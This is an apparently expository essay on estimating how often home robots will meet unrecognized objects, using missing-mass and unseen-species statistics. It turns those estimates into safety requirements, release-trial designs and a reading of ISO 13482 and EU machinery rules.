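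Two years after the first EPIC-KITCHENS recordings, 16 of the volunteers recorded again, and eight of them had moved home. Software trained only on the older videos did markedly worse at recognizing what people were doing in the new ones. The new videos also came from a newer camera and included additional volunteers, so we can't attribute the whole drop to new objects or kitchens. Even so, the drop is a reason not to assume that a robot's test results will hold for years.

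There is less evidence on how the objects in a home change with the seasons. Arnold and colleagues often found seasonal items stored in garages, but they spent only one week with each family, so they could not see when those items were brought into the house. A robot trial in May would miss the glass ornaments, candles and extension cords that many families bring out in December. A yearly average would hide the few weeks when a robot encounters far more unfamiliar objects than usual, several of them breakable or hot. A short trial should either include a holiday or state in its results that it did not.

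What homes contain also varies by country. Arnold and colleagues report that the United States has 3.1% of the world's children but buys more than 40% of the world's toys, so a playroom in Los Angeles is a poor guide to playrooms elsewhere. Los Angeles families also displayed dozens of photographs of themselves, far more than is usual in middle-class homes in Europe and South America. The arepa, a corn cake included in BEHAVIOR's catalog, is a daily food for many people in Venezuela and Colombia, but a robot in Vienna might never see one.

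Income also matters, but the Los Angeles study can't show how much, because all 32 families owned their homes and called themselves middle class. A poorer family may own fewer things but keep them longer, repair them and store food or chemicals in reused containers. If someone fills a soda bottle with bleach, a detector will still identify it as an ordinary soda bottle, and only that person will know what is in it.

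## Estimating how many unknown objects the next home will hold

The next home will contain objects that no published inventory lists, and a developer can estimate their number from the rare objects that are listed. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s, mostly using data on butterflies and words. Their methods need only a log of which kinds of object turned up, how often, and in which homes.

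If a robot's vocabulary is a fixed list of 200 kinds of object, its developer doesn't need an estimator, because an observer can count the objects in each test home that are not on the list. Estimators are for a team that adds everything it logs to the vocabulary and wants to know how many new objects the robot will still meet, where "new" means not yet in the log.

### Counting the kinds seen once

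Suppose a robot has handled 1,000 objects, an observer has named each one, and 60 kinds appear exactly once. Take one object out of the log and pretend that the robot meets it next. It would be new only if no other object in the log is of the same kind, which means that its kind appears exactly once. If we repeat this for all 1,000 objects, 60 of them turn out to be new. The next object should have about the same chance, so the missing mass is about 6%:

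$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{objects observed}}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers. It doesn't require knowing how many kinds of object exist. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes the same problem for a zoologist on an island, where the number of species may be infinite.

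The error range also depends on how many kinds were seen twice, because the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{\Phi_1 + 2\Phi_2}/n$, where $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If 30 kinds appeared twice, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the 95% range is about 4% to 8%. For the least favorable mix of kinds, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an average squared error of about 0.62/n, or a typical error of 2.5 points with 1,000 objects and 20 points with 15.

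An estimate from a small log can look accurate and still be unreliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer would have a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The true value was 21%, which the researchers set by assuming 21 further meanings with a 1% chance each. One more or one fewer meaning that occurred only once would have moved the estimate by almost 7 points. The researchers propose a correction that pulls such fragile estimates toward 50%, but in their synthetic tests it estimated the chance of a new meaning only about as well as Good-Turing, so it does not replace a longer log.

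Very small missing masses are also hard to estimate. If every kind in the log appears at least twice, the formula gives zero, although the robot may well meet something new next year. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution without some assumption about the rare kinds. A developer may therefore learn that the missing mass is below 1% but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%.

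A robot may also need more than one example to learn a kind of object. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next object belongs to a kind seen exactly $k$ times is $(k+1)\Phi_{k+1}/n$. Suppose that among 1,000 objects, 60 kinds appeared once, 30 twice, 20 three times, 15 four times and 12 five times. The next object has a 6% chance of being a new kind and a 30% chance of being a kind seen fewer than five times, including new kinds.

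The Los Angeles refrigerator door held 78 objects, eight of which were the only ones of their kind. This puts the missing mass, the chance that the next object this family adds will be of a kind not already on the door, at about 10%, with a typical error of up to 9 percentage points. The estimate may not hold for other households.

### The same mug every morning

The formula treats the objects as separate draws from one large pool, but the objects in a robot's log are not drawn that way. Suppose all 1,000 objects come from one kitchen over 20 days. The family's mug, kettle and cereal turn up every morning, and perhaps ten kinds of object appear only once. The formula then gives a 1% chance that the next object will be of a new kind. That may be right for the same kitchen, but it is far too low for a kitchen in another home.

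Adding homes doesn't solve this if the analyst still counts individual objects. In an invented log, robots handle 20,000 objects in ten homes, and 100 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 100/20,000, or 0.5%. But one family uses its garlic press several times a week, so the press appears often in the log even though no other home has one. Suppose 80 kinds, like the press, appear repeatedly but in only one home, and together account for 800 of the objects.

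Taking out a whole home at a time, instead of one object, fixes this problem. Of the 20,000 objects, 900 have no match in any other home, including the 100 single objects. About 4.5% of the objects a robot handles in a new home should therefore be of a new kind, nine times the first estimate.

Butterfly collectors have the same problem, because species that like the same spot turn up together. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) argues that it is much more plausible to treat days as independent than to treat individual butterflies as independent. For robots, the natural unit to treat as independent is the home.

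### One more home

The invented log has 180 kinds that only one home had, the 100 that appeared once and the 80 that one family used repeatedly. That is an average of 18 per home, and it is also the forecast for the next home:

$$\text{new kinds in one more home} \approx \frac{\text{kinds found in exactly one home}}{\text{homes}}$$

Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) analyze this formula in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*. Since it compares each home with the nine others, 18 is strictly the forecast for a tenth home after nine, and an eleventh should hold slightly fewer unknown objects. They found this overestimate negligible except in very small samples.

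The robots handled 2,000 objects per home, and 4.5% of those is 90, so the robot in the next home would meet each of the 18 new kinds about five times. If it learns a kind at first sight, only 18 of the 90 objects would be unfamiliar when it meets them, rather than all 90. The forecast assumes that the robot works in the next home for about as long as the robots did in the others. A longer stay would turn up more kinds.

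Ten homes are too few for a tight error range. If the average home in the log has 194 kinds of object, the guarantee that Ayed and colleagues prove allows a typical error of up to 20 kinds, which is more than the forecast itself. With 100 homes, the limit falls below 3 kinds.

Even this guarantee assumes that each kind turns up independently of the others. In real homes they don't, since a family with an aquarium probably also owns a net, a water heater and test strips. Eriksson's rule of thumb is that the dependence is negligible if the number of pairs of kinds that enter the log together is small compared with the number of kinds. A first home with 194 kinds adds 18,721 such pairs, so homes are far from meeting this condition. How to calculate a proper error range for such data is still an open problem.

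A cruder range can be calculated from the counts for each home. Suppose ten homes had 4, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 27 and 60 kinds of object found in none of the other nine. The usual 95% interval for the average runs from about 6 to 30, but a single home can differ much more from the forecast. If the next home comes from the same population, it has roughly a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside even the range from 4 to 60. I would report all ten numbers along with the average, because a designer needs to ask why one home had 60 (a new baby and an aquarium, say).

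### Ten more homes

The naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. In the early 1940s, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species two more years of trapping would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) uses this case to explain a formula that Good and Toulmin later found, which alternately adds and subtracts the counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

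For robots, we can count the homes in which each kind turned up. The invented log has 500 kinds:

| Homes in which a kind turned up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 180 | 75 | 45 | 32 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 56 |

The alternating sum forecasts 90 new kinds of object in ten more homes, which is too low. It subtracts 56 for the 56 kinds found in all ten homes, such as forks and towels, although finding these everywhere is no reason to expect fewer unknown objects. The formula was designed for counts that vary by chance, such as butterfly catches, and the count for forks doesn't vary that way because every home has them.

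Orlitsky and colleagues study a smoothed formula that gives later terms less weight by stopping the sum at a random point and averaging over the possible stopping points. One version with ten terms forecasts about 131 new kinds, an average of 13 per home. This is consistent with a forecast of 18 for the next home, because later homes add fewer new kinds.

The unsmoothed formula is reliable only up to a doubling of the data. For twenty more homes instead of ten, each kind found in all ten homes would count as minus 1,024. Smoothing extends the forecast to about $\log n$ times the existing data, and Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for every distribution. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3 and that of 100 is 4.6, so even a tenfold larger trial only doubles how many times its own size it can look ahead. (The result leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't guarantee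 a forecast for exactly 23 more homes.)

### How quickly new kinds run out

Looking further ahead requires an assumption about the shape of the long tail. The usual one is Heaps' law, which researchers first noticed in texts. After $n$ homes, the number of kinds in the log is

$$S(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

where $K$ and $\beta$ are constants and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The number of new kinds per home is the slope of this curve, $\beta K n^{\beta-1}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls with the square root of the number of homes, so a team needs four times as many homes to halve it. With $\beta = 0.7$, it needs about ten times as many.

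One way to find $\beta$ is to plot the logarithm of the number of kinds against the logarithm of the number of homes and measure the slope. The order of the homes affects the curve, so the analyst should shuffle them many times and average the results. Eriksson recommends a quicker way, dividing the number of kinds found in only one home by the total number of kinds. This works because the curve of kinds against homes has slope $\beta S/n$, and the home-level estimate of that slope is the number of kinds found in only one home divided by $n$. Setting the two equal gives $\beta = 180/500 = 0.36$ for the invented log.

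The forecast is $S\left((1+r)^{\beta} - 1\right)$ new kinds, where $r$ is the number of further homes divided by the number already in the log. For ten more homes, that gives 142, close to the 131 from the smoothed sum. The rate would halve to nine new kinds per home when the log reached about 30 homes, and would fall to one at about 900.

The last figure is far too uncertain to plan with. The team would need about 660 homes if $\beta$ were 0.31, but more than 1,300 if it were 0.41. Ten homes are too few to determine which value is right, or whether the power law still holds for that many homes. New kinds of object might run out sooner than a power law implies, or manufacturers might keep inventing more.

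Eriksson compared such forecasts on real data, including the words of *Hamlet*, butterfly records and messages on a social network. Power-law forecasts were not consistently better than the other methods, even far ahead, where theory favors them. For the messages, shuffling the data completely changed the forecasts, probably because people's behavior on the network changed over time. A robot company could have the same problem if it starts with its employees' apartments and moves on to family homes. Eriksson suggests testing forecasts by predicting the later part of the data from the earlier part, in the order in which they arrived. With ten homes, the company would use the first five to predict the next five.

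The robot dataset *HABIT* (2026) provides enough counts to calculate the ratio. Of its 101 types of object, 42 appear in only one task, so $\beta$ is about 0.42, and doubling the number of tasks would add about 34 types. But the designers chose the objects and deliberately reused many of them, and the list includes laboratory flasks. The result therefore describes how their list might grow and doesn't show how quickly a robot would stop encountering new objects in homes.

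### The nearest use in machine learning

No robotics study appears to have used these estimators for unseen objects. The closest application is *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which estimates how much of what a system meets in use belongs to states with too few training examples. In both wearable-sensor data for activity recognition and hospital records, about 95% of the probability fell on states with fewer than five examples.

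The 95% figure depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the states. In one sensor dataset, they started with 14 activities. Splitting these by sensor tilt gave 44 states, and splitting those again by movement intensity gave 78. Each split raised the estimated share of poorly covered states, and the 95% comes from a still finer division. For the hospital, they sorted only 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to have few examples.

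The calculation also uses each state's share of the sample as its probability, so it assigns zero to the unseen states whose total probability Good-Turing was designed to estimate. The 1,533 recordings in the sensor dataset are overlapping five-second windows from two people, so they are not independent observations.

Their threshold is still worth adopting for home robots, because a developer can set it to the number of examples the robot needs. They also propose weighting each state by its risk. An unfamiliar bottle of drain cleaner could then count for more than an unfamiliar cookie cutter.

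### Thirty homes without an incident

Counts of rare kinds are no help with an event that has never happened. Suppose a robot has worked in 30 homes without hurting anyone. If a share $p$ of all homes would have an incident during such a trial, the chance that $n$ homes all stay clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives it for medical trials as

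$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 30 homes it gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. A trial of 30 homes without an incident is therefore compatible with an incident in almost one home in ten. Sunday tested its laundry robot in 20 homes. Even if nothing went wrong in a trial of that size, the upper bound would be 14%.

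The bound applies only to incidents that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For robots, three-hour visits to 30 homes are much weaker evidence than three-month stays in 30 homes. If nobody checked where the robot put the medicine, a home where it left pills on a low shelf is counted as having no incidents.

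The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups in drug trials. If only six of the 30 homes have a toddler, the bound for homes with toddlers is 39%. (With so few homes, the exact formula is necessary, since 3/6 would give 50%.)

The rule gives an upper bound, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. Regulators use it to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials and that doctors reported only later, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, after 30 homes without an incident, the bound is 10%, but the true share of homes that will have one may be one in a million. Thirty homes are too few to tell the difference.

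### When the homes or the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the next home comes from the same population as the homes in the log. Hobbit's researchers and Sunday both selected their households, so their logs may not represent other homes. A forecast from ten childless apartments can be accurate for an eleventh and much too low for a family with a baby. Adding more childless apartments would narrow the error range but leave the forecast for the family too low. A team can correct this by recruiting different kinds of households and calculating a forecast for each, or at least by weighting each kind by how common it is among the team's customers.

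Labels can make the count too high or too low. If one observer writes "garlic press" and another "garlic crusher", one kind is counted as two, and each may appear in only one home. If 40 of the 180 kinds in the invented log are kinds found in other homes under different names, the forecast falls from 18 to 14. Grouping different kinds under one label hides new kinds and makes the forecast too low.

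Counting object classes involves many decisions about how to name them. *FineART* (2026), a dataset of robot movements, has 657 object classes, which come from a program that corrects spelling, turns plurals into singulars and reduces most names to their main noun. The program keeps the full name if the main noun is too general, as "piece" is in "chess piece".

The worst choice is to let the robot's own detector label the objects. If the detector has a fixed list of 200 labels, it cannot log anything outside that list under its own name. After enough homes, every label will have appeared several times, and the estimated missing mass will be close to zero no matter how many unlisted objects the robot has met. Random detection errors can instead raise the estimate by adding kinds of objects that were never there.

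Changing the vocabulary during the count causes a similar error. The LVIS photographs had 977 kinds in the first 5,000 and 1,203 in a later set of about 100,000, which implies a $\beta$ of only 0.07. But the researchers had meanwhile dropped about 255 kinds. Adding those back gives a $\beta$ of about 0.13, almost twice as high. (Both figures are rough, because the two counts come from different versions of the dataset.)

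A robot team is likely to count unknown objects against a changing vocabulary, because it will have good reason to add an object such as a garlic press as soon as the robot fails on one. Later homes will then seem to hold fewer unknown objects than earlier ones, even if they contain the same things. To avoid this, the observers should keep the original name of every object, and the team should score all the homes at the end against one dated version of the vocabulary.

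## Turning the numbers into safety requirements

To decide which safeguards are practical, a designer usually needs to know only whether a robot fails to recognize about one object a day or about a hundred. Rough estimates can be enough for this, and a short calculation shows which of these estimates a design depends on most.

### From 500 objects a day to ten harmful events

Suppose a robot handles 500 objects a day and fails to recognize 2% of them, which gives 10 encounters. These include familiar kinds with the wrong label, since a mislabelled bottle of bleach is as dangerous as an unknown one. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of the encounters is hazardous, and that the robot's default action, such as putting the thing in the nearest box, goes wrong one time in ten. The expected number of harmful events per robot per day is then

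$$500 \times 0.02 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

A fleet of 10,000 robots would cause 10 harmful events a day. Each robot would cause one only about every three years, so a trial in a few homes would almost certainly miss the problem.

All four inputs are invented. Because they are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result, but some are much more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

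| Input | Starting value | Low and high values | Harmful events per day, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects handled per day | 500 | 50 and 1,000 | 1 and 20 |
| Share unrecognized | 2% | 0.5% and 15% | 2.5 and 75 |
| Share of those that are hazardous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | 1 and 100 |
| Chance that the default action goes wrong | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 and 1 in 2 | 1 and 50 |

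The 15% is the share of objects that OK-Robot's map failed to locate in untidied homes. The other low and high values are guesses. For 10,000 robots, the calculation gives about one harmful event a year if all four inputs are at their low values and 7,500 a day if all four are at their high values. That range is too wide to predict injuries, but the calculation is still useful for comparing designs.

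The hazardous share contributes the most uncertainty because none of the home trials measured it. The default action matters more to a designer because changing it changes how the robot responds to every unrecognized object, including those nobody has thought of.

The inputs also affect one another. Suppose a company adds the most common missing objects to the robot's vocabulary, which cuts encounters with unrecognized objects from 10 a day to 5. If the added objects are all harmless toys, the robot still meets just as many hazardous objects it doesn't recognize, so the hazardous share of encounters doubles and the number of harmful events stays the same.

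### Why ten encounters can outweigh 3,640

Harmful events also differ in severity. In this invented example, the robot has the same 10 encounters a day, or 3,650 a year. Each severity weight is a measure of how much worse an outcome is than a broken toy.

| Unrecognized object | Encounters per year | Chance of harm per encounter | Harmful events per year | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
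| Odd toys, packaging and gadgets | 3,440 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.172 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unusual glassware | 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Medicines | 6 | 1 in 100 | 0.060 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Insecticide | 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.030 | 1,000 | 30 |
| A lit candle | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 5,000 | 50 |

The medicines, insecticide and candle account for 10 of the 3,650 encounters but more than 99% of the weighted harm. People will disagree about the weights, but these objects would still account for about 95% of the weighted harm if the three largest weights were ten times smaller.

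A company that tracks only the encounter rate would teach this robot to recognize half of the odd toys rather than half of the medicines. That would cut its encounters by 47% but its weighted harm by less than 0.1%. Teaching it the medicines would cut weighted harm by 21%, while barely changing the encounter rate.

A designer can set a separate limit for each level of severity to avoid deciding how many broken toys equal a poisoning. Separate limits also prevent a large reduction in broken toys from offsetting a small increase in poisonings.

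### How much the control method changes the collision rate

In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how robots behave around different obstacles. They built 625 scenarios in simulated kitchens, each with one of 18 obstacles near the robot's route. For each route and kitchen, they changed only the obstacle, so a baby, a vase and a trash bin each appeared in the same spot.

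The study tested learned policies and two ways of using a vision-language model. In one, the model picks the next point to drive to, and in the other it writes a short program that sets the robot's speed and distance from the obstacle. A caution index compares how carefully the robot moves near living, fragile and robust obstacles. It is 1 if the robot is always most careful near living things and least careful near robust ones, around 0 if the type of obstacle makes no difference, and −1 if the order is reversed.

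| Control method | Share of goal-reaching runs without a collision | Caution index |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 40.6% to 57.8% | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| Model picks points | 77.8% to 89.5% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Model writes a program | 94.9% to 99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The learned policies' index is weak evidence because it rests on only 6 of the 35 combinations of route and kitchen, but their collision rates are clearer. Among runs that reached the goal, the share with a collision ranged from 0.5% for the best program-writing model to 59.4% for the worst learned policy, more than a hundredfold difference. Recognition failures fell only about fourfold between OK-Robot's homes and later tests in easier settings. The control method may therefore affect collisions more than any realistic improvement in recognition would.

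Instructing a learned policy to be careful did not help. When the instruction named the obstacle and told the robot to slow down and keep its distance, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 70.9% to 67.0%, and the share that reached it without a collision fell from 38.7% to 34.7%. Letting a second model choose among several possible movements raised the collision-free share from 37.9% to 44.6% and the share that reached the goal from 71.0% to 73.0%, although the caution index became worse.

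The models often had the relevant knowledge. When Bae and colleagues asked one model only for a suitable speed and distance, its answers followed the expected order almost perfectly, with an index of 0.98. When the same model had to write the whole program, the index for its chosen values fell to 0.45. Separating the two tasks raised it to 0.97, and every run reached the goal without a collision. But the robot's movements were hardly more sensitive to the type of obstacle than before, because the program was set to slow the robot inside a zone around the obstacle but also kept it too far away to enter that zone.

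The researchers then had the model choose the distance first and fit the slow zone to it. This raised the index for actual movements from 0.38 to 0.58, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 99.5% to 96.5%, and the share without collisions fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. Keeping well clear of everything seems to matter more for avoiding collisions than adjusting to each obstacle.

These tests used small open-weight models and familiar kinds of obstacles, so the collision rates don't carry over to a real home. But the robots often collided with things their models could tell apart, so a larger vocabulary would not have solved the problem.

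### Which response pays at which encounter rate

When a robot asks its family or a remote operator about an unrecognized object, somebody has to spend time answering, so the total time depends directly on the number of encounters. The table shows what happens if the robot asks about every unrecognized object. It assumes that a remote call takes three minutes, roughly the upper limit for the average intervention with Sunday's laundry robot, and that operators work eight hours a day without a pause for $20 an hour.

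| Unrecognized objects per robot per day | Questions to the family | Operators for 10,000 robots | Operator wages per robot per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 a day | 6,250 | $3,000 |
| 10 | 10 a day | 625 | $300 |
| 1 | 1 a day | 63 | $30 |
| 0.1 | 1 every ten days | 6 | $3 |

Enlarging a robot's vocabulary is worthwhile as long as the robot still meets dozens of unlisted objects a day. By the rough LVIS estimates, going from the 50 most common kinds to 100 would remove 100 of 500 daily objects from the unlisted group, or two per added kind. Going from 100 to 200 would remove another 100, or one per added kind. The remaining thousand or so kinds make up only about 75 objects a day, so adding each one would remove about one encounter every two weeks. The main objection to adding kinds in order of frequency is that it leaves dangerous objects for last, so medicines, poisons and things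 that burn should be added by hand, however rarely the robot meets them.

**Stopping and asking** suits a robot that has at most one or two encounters a day with things it doesn't recognize, if we guess that a family will put up with two questions a day. For a robot that handles 500 objects a day, two encounters is a rate of 0.4 per 100. The main objection is that the robot has to detect when it doesn't recognize something. If it wrongly doubts 5% of the 490 objects it recognizes, it will ask about 25 unnecessary questions a day, and the family may start answering without looking. At higher encounter rates, the robot should ask only when a mistake could be serious, for example before putting a bottle where a child could reach it.

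**Safe motion that ignores identity** means moving slowly, gripping gently and keeping clear of everything. It is worth using at any encounter rate, because the time it adds doesn't depend on how many objects the robot fails to recognize. If it adds two seconds per object, a robot that handles 500 objects a day loses about 17 minutes. It works against collisions but does nothing about heat or poison and little about spills. A slow, gentle robot can still set a lit candle under a curtain. In the invented example, the candle, medicines and insecticide caused nearly all the weighted harm.

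**Remote help** becomes affordable once encounters fall to around one per robot per day. At ten per day, wages alone would take $300 of the $499 monthly fee 1X charges for NEO. Real staffing would have to be higher than in the table because many families will want their kitchens cleared at the same time after dinner. The main objection is that an operator sees only what the camera shows, so they can't identify bleach in a soda bottle.

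A setup tour, in which a resident shows the robot around and names unusual things, is worthwhile when a home has many unusual objects that the family uses often. In the invented log of ten homes, the next home was likely to have 18 new kinds of object, which the robot would encounter about 90 times in total. A half-hour tour could prevent most of those encounters, but would hardly be worthwhile for two new kinds met five times each. The tour's main weakness is that it misses closed cupboards and anything the family buys later. However often the robot meets unfamiliar objects, the tour can still cover the most serious hazards if the robot asks where the family keeps medicines and cleaning products. The robot can then stay away from those places without having to recognize anything in them.

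The robot needs a default for when nobody answers its question. Leaving the object where it is will often be safest, though at 10 encounters a day the robot would leave 10 things that it doesn't put away. But this default is wrong for a pill on the floor of a toddler's room, so the robot should also tell somebody what it left.

### How sure a robot should be before it acts

Whether to ask depends on the cost of a mistake. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* describes a robot that plans with explicit prices. Picking up the right object earns 5 points, picking up a wrong one costs 5, and asking a question costs 2. Let $q$ be the chance that the robot has the wrong object. If it acts at once, it can expect $5(1-q) - 5q$ points. If it asks first and picks up the object only after a yes, it can expect $5(1-q) - 2$. Asking is better when $5q$ is greater than 2, so when $q$ is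 above 40%. In general, the robot should ask when

$$q > \frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of the mistake}}$$

(This simplified version looks only one step ahead, while the robot's planner looks up to three.)

With these point values, the robot would pick up a bottle with a 35% chance of being the wrong one. That is reasonable for shampoo, but not for the paper's example of a dangerous error, in which a robot mistakes disinfectant for hairspray. If the penalty for that error were 500 points instead of 5, the robot should ask whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.4%.

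Such a low threshold is useful only if the robot's estimate of $q$ is accurate. The system therefore looks up similar requests and pictures in a labelled collection and checks how often the vision-language model was right about them, instead of relying on the model's own confidence. If it finds few similar examples, its uncertainty rises, so the robot may ask about an unfamiliar object even when the model's confidence is high. About 1,000 labelled images were enough for useful estimates.

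The physical trials mentioned earlier used ten scenes of seven objects each and open-ended instructions such as picking out all the medical objects. The versions that used the estimates did significantly better than two versions in which GPT-5.1 decided without them. One of the GPT-5.1 versions used the same perception software but did no better than the other. This suggests that its main problem was acting too early, and that better recognition alone would not have fixed it. Asking is harder in a home, where the person who knows the answer may be out.

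### A test before release

A company can't measure rare harm directly in a trial of realistic size. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 robot-days without a harmful event, for example 100 homes for 30 days each, to show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once per 1,000 robot-days. Even that rate would allow up to 10 harmful events a day across 10,000 robots. Showing that the rate is below a limit a hundred times lower would take 300,000 robot-days without a harmful event.

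Testing two inputs separately is more efficient. A trial in homes can measure how often the robot fails to recognize something dangerous, and a staged trial can measure how often its default action then goes wrong.

The home trial could use 100 homes for 30 days each, including at least 30 with a child under five. Families should choose the objects and chores, and the company should not tidy up, remove carpets or exclude homes with pets. An operator should watch the robot and stop it before it hurts anyone, and the log should record what the robot was about to do.

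Reviewers then name and log the objects in a random sample of the video, as described earlier. They also record where each object ended up and whether a child or pet could reach it there. The log must include the software version and the reason for every question, stop and takeover.

Somebody outside the company should choose the dangerous objects for the staged trial and keep the list secret until testing starts. The list should include half-hidden medicines, hot pans and chemicals in reused bottles. Each run should use a different object or arrangement where possible.

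Suppose reviewers watch all the video from the homes and find 30 dangerous unrecognized encounters in the 3,000 robot-days. The 95% upper limit is about 41, or 0.0136 per robot-day. Suppose also that the robot goes through 3,000 staged encounters without a wrong action, which puts the upper limit for that chance at 0.1%. Multiplying the two limits gives

$$0.0136 \times 0.001 = 0.0000136$$

harmful events per robot-day, or about 50 a year across 10,000 robots. This limit is over 70 times lower than the one from the home trial alone. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones. If dangerous encounters cluster in a few homes, the company should calculate a wider limit from the counts for each home.

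Watching all the video may take too much work. If reviewers watched a random tenth and found three dangerous encounters, the upper limit would be 0.026 per robot-day, only about double the limit from watching all of it.

Fifty events a year may be acceptable if they are broken cups, but would be intolerable if they were poisonings. Limiting poisonings and fires to one a year across 10,000 robots would require the default action to go wrong at most once in about 50,000 dangerous encounters. Showing that would take about 150,000 staged runs without a failure, which is hardly possible with physical robots. A more practical way to meet the limit is to reduce the number of dangerous encounters, for instance by keeping the robot out of the medicine cabinet and away from the stove.

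After passing, the company could start with 1,000 homes and collect 30,000 robot-days in the first month. If harmful events happened once per 1,000 robot-days, there would be about 30. Even if families reported only one in ten, the company could expect about three reports, with a 5% chance of receiving none. If families reported only one in a hundred, receiving no reports would be almost meaningless. The company therefore has to measure the reporting rate, for example by calling a random sample of households and asking what went wrong.

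The company can add the new counts and robot-days to those from the trial as long as the software and the kinds of household stay similar. A software update that changes how the robot treats unknown objects needs a new staged trial. Before the launch, the company should also decide what to do if the limit is exceeded, such as having all robots leave unknown objects alone until the company finds the cause.

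### What ISO 13482 and the EU Machinery Regulation require

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which covers "mobile servant robots" among other personal care robots. ISO last confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2014) in 2020. One clause deals with hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, which would include treating a medicine container as an ordinary one. *Personal care robots*, a consumer brochure from the British standards body BSI, also lists such decisions among the hazards a manufacturer should assess.

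ISO registered the final draft of a second edition for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO (2024), keeps a clause on autonomous decisions and adds commercial service robots to the standard's scope. None of the headings in the draft's general requirements mentions unfamiliar objects.

Two companion documents are closer to the release test. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1* describes methods for testing the reliability of autonomous decisions, with guidance on test conditions and choosing samples. ISO's application guidelines include example risk assessments for high-risk and low-risk mobile servant robots.

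The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from January 20, 2027. It may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to be such an appliance, but a humanoid that does many different chores is harder to classify.

Where the regulation applies, the manufacturer has to estimate the severity and probability of possible injuries. The assessment must cover intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that goes against the instructions but follows from predictable human behavior. A company that forecasts from its own trial that there will be 18 new kinds of object in the next home can hardly argue that unfamiliar objects are unforeseeable, even though nobody can foresee every object in every home.

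The regulation also requires manufacturers to first eliminate hazards or minimize risks through the design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. For example, designing a robot so that it can't open the medicine cabinet fits the rules better than telling parents in the manual to lock it.

The more specific requirements mostly concern movement. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. It doesn't have to identify what it detects. The control system must also keep the machine from dropping what it holds. These rules cover a robot that bumps into a child or drops a vase, but a robot that puts insecticide beside the cereal would fall under the general risk assessment.

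Under the European Union's rules, someone who supervises an autonomous mobile machine from a distance may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. An operator who steers the arm to pick up a garlic press does more than that, so the company would presumably have to meet the rules for remote-controlled machinery too. The rules also require machines whose behavior can evolve to record their safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must keep these data for a year, but only to prove conformity when an authority asks, so a company that wants to estimate encounter rates should plan to collect separate data with the families' consent.

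In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) largely moved the rules for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions, such as those on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. BEUC, a European consumer organization quoted in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, objected that leaving details to later acts could undermine existing safeguards.

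The change may leave a gap for object recognition. Under the European Union's explanatory text, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Systems that serve only convenience or user assistance do not qualify. A manufacturer could argue that this excludes a detector for sorting groceries, even though a wrong label could lead the robot to put drain cleaner next to the juice.

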